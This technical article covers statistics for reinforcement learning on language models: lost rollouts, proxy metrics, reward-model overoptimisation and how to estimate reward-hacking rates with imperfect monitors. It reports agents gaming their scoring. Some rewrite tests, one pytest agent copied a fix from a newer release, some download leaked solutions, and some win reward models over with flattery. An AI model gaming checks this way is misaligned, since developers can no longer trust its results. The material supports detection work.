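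**Timeouts** are harder to classify, because a slow server and a slow agent can both cause them. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, RL made the trained agents work longer, in one case raising the average from 19.4 to 29.6 turns per task. Under a 600-second limit, the untrained model never timed out, while most trained checkpoints timed out 4 to 22 times. Ignoring timeouts would therefore remove more attempts from the trained models than from the untrained one. In another case from the benchmark, some components registered under one identity and reported another, an infrastructure fault that led automatic health checks to cancel 224 of 455 trials. The agent in charge then trained on 26 cancelled trials as if the model had failed them.

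**Parsing failures** raise the same dilemma Cursor faced. *PEARL* (2026), which trains models to set up optimisation problems, excludes malformed tool calls, incomplete outputs and early crashes. It argues that penalising them would teach the model to avoid tools altogether. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), on agents that search the web, excludes connection timeouts and server errors but ends a rollout with a reward of 0 if a tool call has the wrong format. Cursor's experience favours the second approach, since the model controls the format of its calls but not the state of the server. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), also on search agents, reports that a small model often collapsed into malformed calls after about 40 steps. The project stops such rollouts immediately and treats them as format violations.

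*SynPlanResearch-R1* does not use incomplete rollouts to update the model directly, but it still counts their rewards in the group's average, which changes the advantages of the other rollouts. For example, if two of eight rollouts pass, four fail and two are incomplete with a reward of 0, each pass has an advantage of +1.73. Removing the incomplete rollouts before computing the average would lower that advantage to +1.41.

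**Truncation** at the length limit is another disputed case. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, originally penalised truncated responses but found that this could punish sound reasoning just for being long. Excluding truncated responses from the update raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

Later evidence on excluding truncated responses is mixed. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), exclusion helped at shorter limits but hurt at 32,000 tokens, where the model trained with the penalty wrote more concisely and scored higher. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of RL techniques, also found clear benefits from exclusion at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but longer responses at 20,000. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of truncated responses excluded from training. Excluding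 more made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit, and accuracy rose quickly before declining. This resembles a mild form of the Cursor problem, because the model is no longer penalized for running out of space. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found no benefit from exclusion in small trials, and Cursor kept overlong rollouts in that model's training.

Truncation also complicates measurement. If truncated responses score 0, then

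overall accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy among those that finish.

Suppose 60% of responses finish and half of these are correct, for an overall accuracy of 30%. If 90% later finish and 40% of these are correct, overall accuracy rises to 36% while accuracy among finished responses falls by 10 points. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows this pattern. About 40% of responses were truncated at first, and over the first 100 steps, accuracy among finished responses fell sharply while overall accuracy rose. The finished group may have gained harder problems whose responses used to be truncated, or shorter reasoning may have led to more mistakes. A developer needs both the completion rate and the accuracy among finished responses to tell that the early gain came from more responses finishing.

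**Groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail** give GRPO no training signal, so *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which removes them and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this to the rest of the recipe raised the AIME score from 42 to 50. *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images and video, removes these groups along with rollouts whose interaction with the environment broke down. Truncation can affect which groups remain. In *DLER* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, all 16 rollouts received no reward for about half of the prompts early in training, mainly because the responses were too long. The usable prompts were disproportionately easy ones that the model could already solve within the length limit.

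**Long rollouts** can go missing because they finish late. Many systems generate rollouts continuously and train on whichever have finished. MiniMax, which developed the agent RL framework *Forge*, warns that this fills early training with short, easy tasks and later training with clusters of hard ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same early bias, and its developers can discard short samples that return first. Solar Open 2's developers generate several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sort them by length and draw one rollout from each length band.

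A long rollout may also begin under one version of the model and end several updates later. Solar Open 2 records which version produced each token and drops the rollout if too few of its tokens are recent. Otherwise, it excludes only the outdated tokens from the update. Long rollouts are the most likely to be dropped. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes systems that filter by completion time from its mathematical analysis, because such filters can favour short responses.

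### How the Sample Mixer keeps batches balanced

These losses vary by type of task, so a run that mixes tasks can drift from the proportions its developers chose. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of models, describes the Sample Mixer, a tool for preventing this. Across 25 of the run's data sources, the average number of tokens per rollout varied by a factor of 90 and the average duration by a factor of 66. Without correction, fast sources would crowd out slow ones.

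For each source, the Mixer first estimates how many groups of rollouts the system must generate:

groups to generate = B / r

B is the number of groups training needs from the source at each step, and r is the acceptance rate, the share of groups that survive filtering. If training needs 100 groups and half survive, the system must generate 200. The Mixer lets each source run somewhat more groups than this, with a larger margin for slow sources, and updates the estimates during the run.

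It then decides which source to draw from next. With A groups already accepted for the current batch, a source has the weight

½ × B / r + ½ × (B − A) / r.

In the example, the weight starts at 200 and falls to 120 once 80 groups have been collected. If the weight depended only on the shortfall, it would drop to 40, and the system would nearly stop generating from that source, then speed up again for the next batch. In the developers' simulation, the combined formula kept the workload steadier than using the shortfall alone and filled batches more evenly than using the fixed target alone.

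The Mixer also estimates how much memory each new rollout will need and sends it to a machine with room. When a batch fills up, unfinished rollouts pause and resume after the update, so they are not dropped just for being long. At the start of a run, however, short rollouts finish first even within one slow source, so a batch can contain the right number from every source and still be biased towards short ones. The Mixer therefore fills gaps in the first batch with completed groups from slow sources that it stored earlier.

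This design makes an ordinary sample ratio test on the final batch almost useless, because the Mixer fills each source's quota whatever happens upstream. If a fault cut the acceptance rate from 50% to 25%, the system would generate 400 groups instead of 200, and training would still receive 100. The fault would show up in the acceptance rate, so developers should monitor that rate and record why each group failed. MiMo's Penalty Module is a suitable place to record these reasons. Its rules detect infrastructure failures, garbled text, repetition and calls to unavailable tools, and developers can set a rule to count an event without changing the training.

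### Testing losses directly

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. A developer randomly assigns 8,000 prompts to an old checkpoint and another 8,000 to a new one, and runs one rollout per prompt. Both checkpoints truly solve half of their tasks. The old one loses 160 rollouts at random, and the new one loses 400 rollouts, all of them failures, perhaps because they ran out of time.

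| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts started | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Rollouts lost | 160 | 400 |
| Rollouts left | 7,840 | 7,600 |
| Passes among those left | 3,920 | 4,000 |
| Apparent pass rate | 50.0% | 52.6% |

The apparent gain of 2.6 percentage points is 3.3 standard errors, so a standard significance test would declare the new checkpoint better. The usual sample ratio test compares 7,840 and 7,600 with an expected 7,720 each:

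χ² = 120² / 7,720 + 120² / 7,720 ≈ 3.73, which gives p ≈ 0.05.

That is about 100 times Microsoft's threshold, so the test would raise no alarm. But the developer also knows that each checkpoint started with exactly 8,000 rollouts, and can compare the loss rates of 2% and 5%. The combined loss rate is 3.5%, so

z = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/8,000 + 1/8,000)) ≈ 10.3.

Chance would almost never produce a difference of ten standard errors. The chi-square test gives a different result because it allows for randomness in how many units each group received. With 15,440 surviving rollouts, random assignment alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 124, and the actual gap of 240 is less than twice that. Here the developer fixed the number of rollouts in each group in advance, and random losses at the combined rate would typically produce a gap of only about 23.

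Web companies often cannot compare the number of users who started with the number recorded, because a user who leaves before the page loads may leave no record. RL software starts every rollout itself, so RL teams should record how many start and test directly whether the share that goes missing differs between checkpoints. With 8,000 rollouts per checkpoint, of which 2% normally go missing, a difference of about 0.8 percentage points would cross Microsoft's threshold.

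The test shows that the checkpoints lost different shares of their rollouts, but not how much the missing rollouts distort the result. lukasvermeer.nl describes a way to bound the distortion by assuming first that all missing rollouts failed and then that all succeeded. The old checkpoint's pass rate then lies between 49% and 51%, and the new one's between 50% and 55%. These ranges overlap, so the data cannot show which checkpoint is better. Developers can often narrow the ranges by reading the logs of lost rollouts or rerunning those that an infrastructure fault interrupted, which a web company can't do with a user who has left.

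Equal loss rates can still hide a bias. If each checkpoint lost 400 rollouts, but one lost only failures and the other only successes, z would be zero and their apparent pass rates would be 52.6% and 47.4%. Counting losses separately by cause and by type of task makes it more likely that someone will notice such a bias. Dmitriev and colleagues likewise test the ratio within each segment of users, partly to guard against Simpson's paradox, where a trend within the segments disappears or reverses when the segments are combined.

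To find the source of a mismatch, Microsoft's analysts check whether it affects only some segments, whether a filter caused it and whether it was there from the start. An RL team can compare the number of rollouts started, finished, parsed, scored and used in the update for each environment, then look for the fault at the step where the number drops unexpectedly.

### Choosing a baseline

In an A/B test with fixed groups, the expected split stays the same throughout. During an RL run, the expected share of surviving rollouts changes because the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts on which every attempt succeeds keeps rising, so dynamic sampling removes more and more groups from a healthy run. For a prompt with pass rate p and 16 independent rollouts, the chance that the group survives is

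1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

This is almost 100% when p is 0.5, 81% when p is 0.9 and 28% when p is 0.98. A developer who tested current counts against those from the first steps would therefore get an alarm just because the model had improved. A/B tests that shift users towards the better version as results come in have a similar problem, because the expected split then depends on the results so far (lukasvermeer.nl).

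For dynamic sampling, the developer can calculate the expected survival rate by applying the formula to each prompt's pass rate and averaging the results. Applying it to the source's average pass rate can give the wrong answer. If half of a source's prompts have a 98% pass rate and half have a 2% pass rate, the average of 50% would imply that nearly all groups survive, but only 28% will. The pass rates need to be measured before the filter, because the average among surviving groups can understate both the level and the gain. For prompts that improve from 90% to 98%, that average rises only from about 88% to 93%.

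Crashes, timeouts and parsing failures have no such formula. The most reliable baseline for them is an earlier checkpoint run at the same time on the same kinds of prompts, with the same limits and with the training filters turned off. Running this comparison at every step would take a lot of compute, so between comparisons a team could test the rate of each type of lost rollout against its rate in a recent stretch of the run that it has inspected. A baseline that updates automatically can hide a slow drift, as KL divergence from the previous model does, so the team should also keep a fixed reference from early in the run.

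Even when rollouts are missing for a legitimate reason, the remaining data may not be representative. In *Singularity-Bench*, RL raised the share of one agent's episodes that ran past 60 turns from 2.7% to 12.6%. More timeouts are expected from such an agent, and the extra work may be useful. But a comparison that excludes those timeouts will still overstate the agent's performance, so the developer should either count them as failures for both checkpoints or give both enough time to finish.

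## Testing a proxy against the outcome it stands for

Even with no rollouts missing, a pass rate is only a proxy for what the developer wants, such as repairs that work. Similarly, web companies want to know whether people will still use a product in six months, but most of their tests end within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms usually run a short test and extrapolate the long-term outcome from a short-term proxy. They therefore need to test whether changes that move the proxy also move the outcome.

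### Experiments with known answers

One way to test a proxy is to collect past experiments whose value to users is already clear, and check whether the proxy improved in the good ones and worsened in the bad ones. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a system that does this at Bing. For one of its collections, a panel of analysts worked with each experiment's owner to label the experiment good or bad for users. They used user studies and feedback as well as metrics, because labels based only on the existing metrics would have favoured those metrics. Bing's decisions about which changes to launch were poor labels, because it ran many tests only to learn and shipped some changes that users never noticed.

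The system then scores each metric:

label agreement = experiments where the metric moved significantly in the right direction / all experiments

A metric can have low agreement because it moves in the wrong direction or because it rarely moves. Sessions per user, the key component of Bing's OEC, had the lowest agreement of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, because short experiments seldom changed it. Small changes to a metric's definition also affected agreement. Bing measured users' effort by the time to their first click. Counting only clicks after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds tripled the agreement, and where the two versions moved significantly in opposite directions, the new version was correct.

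A company without such labels can compare the proxy with the long-term metric across its past tests. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = correlation between the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

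More users mean less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose metric A's true effects have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome's, but its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. Metric B's correlation is 0.5, and its noise variance equals the variance of its true effects. A's quality is 0.27 and B's is 0.35, so B is better. With ten times as many users, A's quality rises to 0.60 and B's to 0.48, so A is better. An RL team faces the same trade-off when it chooses between expert review of a few rollouts and an automatic score for thousands.

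In 307 tests of a recommendation system, the best combination of three metrics reached a proxy quality of only 0.30. Under the statistical model that Tripuraneni and colleagues use, a proxy of that quality moves in the same direction as the true outcome about 60% of the time. This figure includes the many changes that have almost no effect.

Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If the treatment group happens to contain more heavy users, both the proxy and the outcome will rise. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulate tests in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. The measured effects then have a correlation of

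(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53.

As one remedy, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment at random and measuring the proxy on one half and the outcome on the other. An RL team could similarly use one set of held-out prompts to compare checkpoints on the proxy and another set to compare them on the outcome.

### The surrogate index and the Netflix study

When no past experiment has long-term results, ordinary records may help. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction:

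1. In records from outside the experiment, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures.
2. Apply this model to everyone in the short experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in past records, each extra mathematics point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and each extra reading point with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

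The estimate depends on three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's characteristics. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-term measures. And those measures must predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. The second assumption can't be tested with these data alone, because neither set contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme by hiding one site's long-term results and predicting them from the other sites' records. The estimate from six quarters of data was close to the effect over nine years, and its standard error for employment was 35% smaller.

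*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a simple surrogate index at Netflix, which used only the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its 63-day result in 1,098 treatment groups. The predicted and measured results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the predictions, 79% were significant gains at 63 days (the precision), and these made up 65% of all the significant gains at 63 days (the recall). None of the changes that would have been launched proved significantly harmful.

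The 95% figure makes the method look better than it is. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's report that about 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. The 79% and 86.5% shares differ by 7.5 points, so at least 7.5% of the conclusions must have differed, whereas 95% agreement would mean only 5% differed. And because the 63 days include the first 14, the study partly compares the proxy with itself.

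Precision and recall are more informative. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 1.54 times as many two-week tests (1 / 0.65) to find the same number of improvements, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it could run up to four times as many. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix later compared a new proxy with the old one on 123 past tests and adopted the new one. Netflix chose those tests because they resembled the future tests in which it would use the proxy.

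### How a good predictor can mislead

The experts at the workshop agreed that short-term gains rarely turn into long-term losses. Sigerson and colleagues list some exceptions, including changes to content quality, which is the exception closest to reward hacking. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality controls, including those against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

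In medicine, the surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a proxy but harms the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, and patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased deaths from heart disease.

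*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the proxy, such as a toxic side effect. In a simple linear form,

effect on outcome = value of one unit of the proxy × effect on the proxy + effect by other routes.

If a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by suppressing irregular heartbeats but causes 25 through its toxicity, the proxy (irregular heartbeats) improves while deaths rise by 15 per 1,000.

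A proxy can also predict an outcome without influencing it. People with more free time use a service more this week and are more likely to stay for months, but a notification that brings them back this week gives them no more free time. A workshop participant called one version of this "metric gaming". A company might find that day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity and start sending notifications every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise but no longer predict day-60 activity as it used to.

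RL is closer to metric gaming than to an ordinary product change, because it optimises the model against the proxy. Passing tests may predict correct code very well among honest attempts, but that correlation is not evidence that the code is correct when an agent has learned to rewrite the tests.

### Training on a proxy and scoring with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in RLHF. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human:

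1. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one to which it gave the higher score.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They used RL to train a language model to earn a high score from a proxy.
4. The gold model scored the same language model's answers but never influenced the RL.

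The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope, α − β log d − β, to zero puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold score equals β × d. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.4:

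| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8.00 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 |

The whole gain disappears at 2.72 times the peak distance, whatever the values of α and β. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak to d = 6.4, which doubles the KL divergence there. Larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the language model could move further before its gold score fell. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

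Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy sooner.

Penalising KL divergence kept the model closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. A KL limit from one method does not apply to another, because RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

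### Later evidence on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model, and the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

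Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. For larger proxies, log M fitted significantly worse than √(log M).

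Their theory limits the gain to roughly

√(2 × the smaller of KL divergence and log M),

in units of the standard deviation of the gold score, if all the comparisons are relevant to the prompt. More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 40%. The KL divergence that the data can support grows with log M, so doubling the data adds only 0.69. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of RL, so their limits may not apply directly to real RL runs.

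The smooth curve is less likely to hold for today's agents. Gao and colleagues did not expect it to apply to models that actively manipulate their scoring, and their own models were too weak to do that. Agents can now do it by rewriting the tests they are scored on. After one successful hack, reward can stop tracking quality within a few training steps, so a developer can't rely on a curve fitted to the early part of a run to predict when that will happen.

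### Plotting the gap

The practical version of this experiment is to plot the training reward beside a held-out measure and look for the point where they part. A useful plot needs three lines, because a gap between two can mean different things. Here are invented figures for a coding agent:

| | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward on training prompts | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Same scorer on held-out prompts | 0.53 | 0.70 |
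| Held-out measure on held-out prompts | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The gap between the first and last lines grows from 0.05 to 0.23. Of that 0.18 increase, 0.03 comes from a wider gap between the first two lines, which suggests overfitting because the agent improved more on familiar prompts. The other 0.15 comes from a wider gap between two ways of scoring the same prompts, which suggests that the agent is exploiting the scorer.

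A growing gap is not always a problem. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still improves quality, but by less than the proxy suggests:

expected gain in quality / gain in proxy = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of each gain is real, and the gap widens steadily while the model improves. In the table, the scorer rises by 0.17 on held-out prompts and the held-out measure rises by 0.02, so the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.12. A drop in this ratio well below its earlier level is a warning sign, and a negative ratio is a stronger one. Checking a noisy curve often will also produce false alarms. The best way to find the cause is to read rollouts that the scorer passes and the held-out measure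 fails, starting with those from around when the ratio dropped.

### Choosing a held-out measure

For RLHF, the check that takes the fewest resources is a second reward model. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and used only one of them for RL. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward model no longer carried over to the held-out model. This shows that a held-out model can detect over-optimisation, but both halves came from the same dataset, so the two models probably shared any bias in how people had judged the answers.

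Hidden tests, like the check that exposed cheating in *Countdown-Code*, are better suited to coding agents. The agent must not be able to read or edit them. They should come from a different author or method than the visible tests, because a second set by the same author may omit the same requirements.

Human review can catch requirements that no test covers, and Bing's panel shows how to gather evidence beyond the existing metrics. But human review is slow. If reviewers truly prefer the new checkpoint's answer 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

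Measuring disagreement among reward models requires no new labels. The developer trains several reward models, from different starting points or on different data, and tracks how widely their scores for the same answer vary. A growing spread suggests that the language model has reached answers that the reward models can't score reliably. Most of the evidence concerns a related use, training against a group of reward models instead of one, so it is weaker support for using disagreement as an alarm. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such groups reduce over-optimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that the groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

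Simple statistics show why the alarm can fail. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then on average

variance of the scores across models = σ²(1 − ρ).

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the spread between their scores reveals only a fifth of the error variance. If all the models overrate flattery by the same amount, the spread won't show it. Averaging the scores of five such models still leaves 84% of a single model's error variance.

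### Shared flaws and outdated validation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model stands in for the labels, and that real labels can also differ from what people want. A held-out measure built from the same kind of labels has the same flaw. Lambert notes that preference data can favour supportive answers over accurate ones. In that case, a model that learns to flatter its users will score higher on both the training reward and the held-out reward model, so the two scores will not diverge. Wang and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of training can make this worse, because models and their evaluators adapt to each other and may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

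Agreement between the held-out measure and the training scorer is weaker evidence the more similar the two are. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model built on Meta's Llama and proxies from Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes shared quirks less likely than if all the models came from one family. A developer can reduce the risk further by pairing measures that fail in different ways, such as hidden tests and expert review.

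Validation can also go out of date. Most workshop participants thought that a proxy works only for the kind of experiment used to validate it, so a proxy validated on notification tests could be badly misleading in a ranking test. Companies also stop obviously harmful experiments early, which leaves little evidence about how the proxy behaves when a change does serious damage. Both problems occur in RL. A reward model that matches human judgments on 90% of an old checkpoint's answers may do much worse on answers from a model trained to maximize its scores. Developers also seldom continue a run that has visibly gone wrong.

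Bing's collection suggests a partial remedy, though there is no direct evidence yet that it works for RL. A team could save checkpoints from past runs, including some that learned to hack the reward, and have experts label them. It could then test whether each new held-out measure ranks the checkpoints correctly. Labelling the current model's answers as well would cover behaviour that the old checkpoints never showed.

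Gao and colleagues estimate how much fresh labels could help if developers also used them to retrain the reward model. Splitting the same total distance into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 8 from 1.35 to 5.78. They assume that each new reward model is as reliable as the first and that the distances from successive rounds add up, but they tested neither assumption.

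## Measuring how often the model cheats

A held-out measure can show that the reward has diverged from quality, but not how many rollouts cheated or how they did it. Few tasks allow the exact check that *Countdown-Code* has, so most developers must rely on a monitor that makes mistakes and a few human reviewers. The reviewers can't read everything, because one training step in *MiMo-V2.6* produces about 25,000 rollouts, which average more than 100,000 tokens each. The hack rate is therefore a guardrail metric that developers have to estimate, and a careless estimate can be several times too high or too low.

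### From flags to a hack rate

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw rollouts at random, before any filter has removed some of them.
2. Apply a monitor that flags suspected hacks.
3. Have people read some of the flagged rollouts and some of the unflagged ones.
4. Use their verdicts to correct the flagged rate.
5. Do this separately for each environment.

The readers first need a written definition of a hack. Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what the model exploits, which gives the readers four things to check: surface features such as length or flattery, shortcuts such as inventing reasoning to support a guessed answer, blind spots in the scorer, and the environment, including its tests and logs. Whether an action counts as a hack can also depend on the task. Looking up how a newer release fixed a bug is normally good engineering, but Xiaomi counts it as cheating when the task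 is to work out the fix from the bug report.

Two numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of hacks that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest rollouts that it leaves alone. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts are hacks, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest rollouts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
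| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are real. The flagged rate of 5.75% is almost six times the hack rate, because honest rollouts are so common that even a small share of false alarms outnumbers the hacks. In general,

flagged rate = hack rate × sensitivity + (1 − hack rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the hack rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

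hack rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%, as it should.

When hacks are rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the corrected hack rate. Assuming a specificity of 96% gives a hack rate of 2.3%, while assuming 94% gives −0.3%, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity matter less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% gives 1.15%. If people read 1,000 honest rollouts to measure the specificity, its standard error is 0.69 percentage points. This leads to a standard error of 0.92 points in the hack rate, nearly as large as the hack rate itself.

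When people can read rollouts from the current batch, they will learn more by sampling the flagged and unflagged rollouts separately:

hack rate = flagged share × hacks among flagged + unflagged share × hacks among unflagged
= 0.0575 × 0.139 + 0.9425 × 0.0021 ≈ 0.80% + 0.20% = 1%.

Reading 300 flagged and 500 unflagged rollouts gives a standard error of about 0.23 points, a quarter of the previous figure, with less reading. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged rollouts, where a sample of 500 would contain one hack on average. A team that read only the flagged rollouts would not learn what the monitor misses.

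The correction works much better for estimating changes in the hack rate than for estimating its level. If the flagged rate rises from 5.75% to 8.75%, the hack rate has risen by 3 / 0.75 = 4 points, and a one-point error in the specificity would change this estimate by only about 0.05 points. This assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same as the model changes. Honest rollouts could set off more false alarms if they grow longer or use more tools, so people need to read fresh samples during the run.

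### Finding rare hacks

A hack that is rare today may still matter, since RL amplifies whatever earns reward. The chance of seeing no hacks in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − hack rate)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, a developer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 rollouts.

Dividing 3 by the hack rate gives roughly the number of rollouts people need to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one hack. Conversely, if they read 3,000 rollouts carefully and find no hacks, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

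These figures assume that the readers recognise every hack. A monitor with 80% sensitivity would need about 3,740 rollouts, and with 95% specificity it would raise about 187 false alarms for every three real hacks. The rollouts should come from different prompts, because attempts at the same task tend to exploit the same loophole. One rollout from each of Xiaomi's 1,568 prompts per step would provide enough rollouts after two steps.

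Random sampling works poorly when a hack occurs in only one environment. Suppose an environment supplies 2% of the rollouts and the model hacks in 1% of those. The overall rate is 0.02%, so the developer would need to sample about 15,000 rollouts from the whole run for a 95% chance of seeing one hack. Sampling 300 rollouts from that environment gives the same chance. Sampling 300 from each of 25 environments requires 7,500 rollouts in total. To get the overall hack rate, the developer weights each environment's rate by its share of the run's rollouts.

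The monitor's accuracy can also vary by environment. Downloading a software package is routine in one task and a way to steal the answer in another, so using the specificity measured on the first task could badly distort the estimated cheating rate for the second.

### Xiaomi's screening and audits

Xiaomi starts looking for hacks before training. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then receives all four attempts with their logs, the tests and the reference solution. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. A passing attempt judged wrong suggests that the tests miss something, while a failing attempt judged correct suggests that the tests are too strict or that something broke.

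Four attempts per task reliably catch only common hacks. If an agent cheats on a task 10% of the time, there is a 34% chance that it will cheat in at least one of four attempts. During training, where each task gets 16 attempts, that chance rises to 81%.

The main problem in tasks based on real software projects was leaked solutions. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and looked for the fix in its source code. Others downloaded the corrected file, copied the whole updated project or read the original developers' discussion of the fix. In response, Xiaomi deleted build logs, caches and later versions from the environments and blocked network access to published fixes.

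A separate "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for remaining loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the agent found many that the developers had not seen in training. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could not cheat in any environment. That result depends on how capable the agent is, and a model that improves through RL may find loopholes the agent missed.

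Xiaomi therefore also audited rollouts throughout the run. For most coding tasks, a grading agent compared all the attempts in a group and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that one had relied on a leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for both models.

This is good evidence that obvious cheating did not dominate the run, but it isn't an estimate of the true hack rate. Two percent of the rollouts in a step is still about 500. If the grader never flagged a rollout that didn't hack but caught only half of those that did, a confirmed share of 2% would mean a true rate of 4%. The rate could also differ between tasks. Coding makes up 68% of the training mix, so if all the confirmed hacks were in coding, the share among coding rollouts could be almost 3%.

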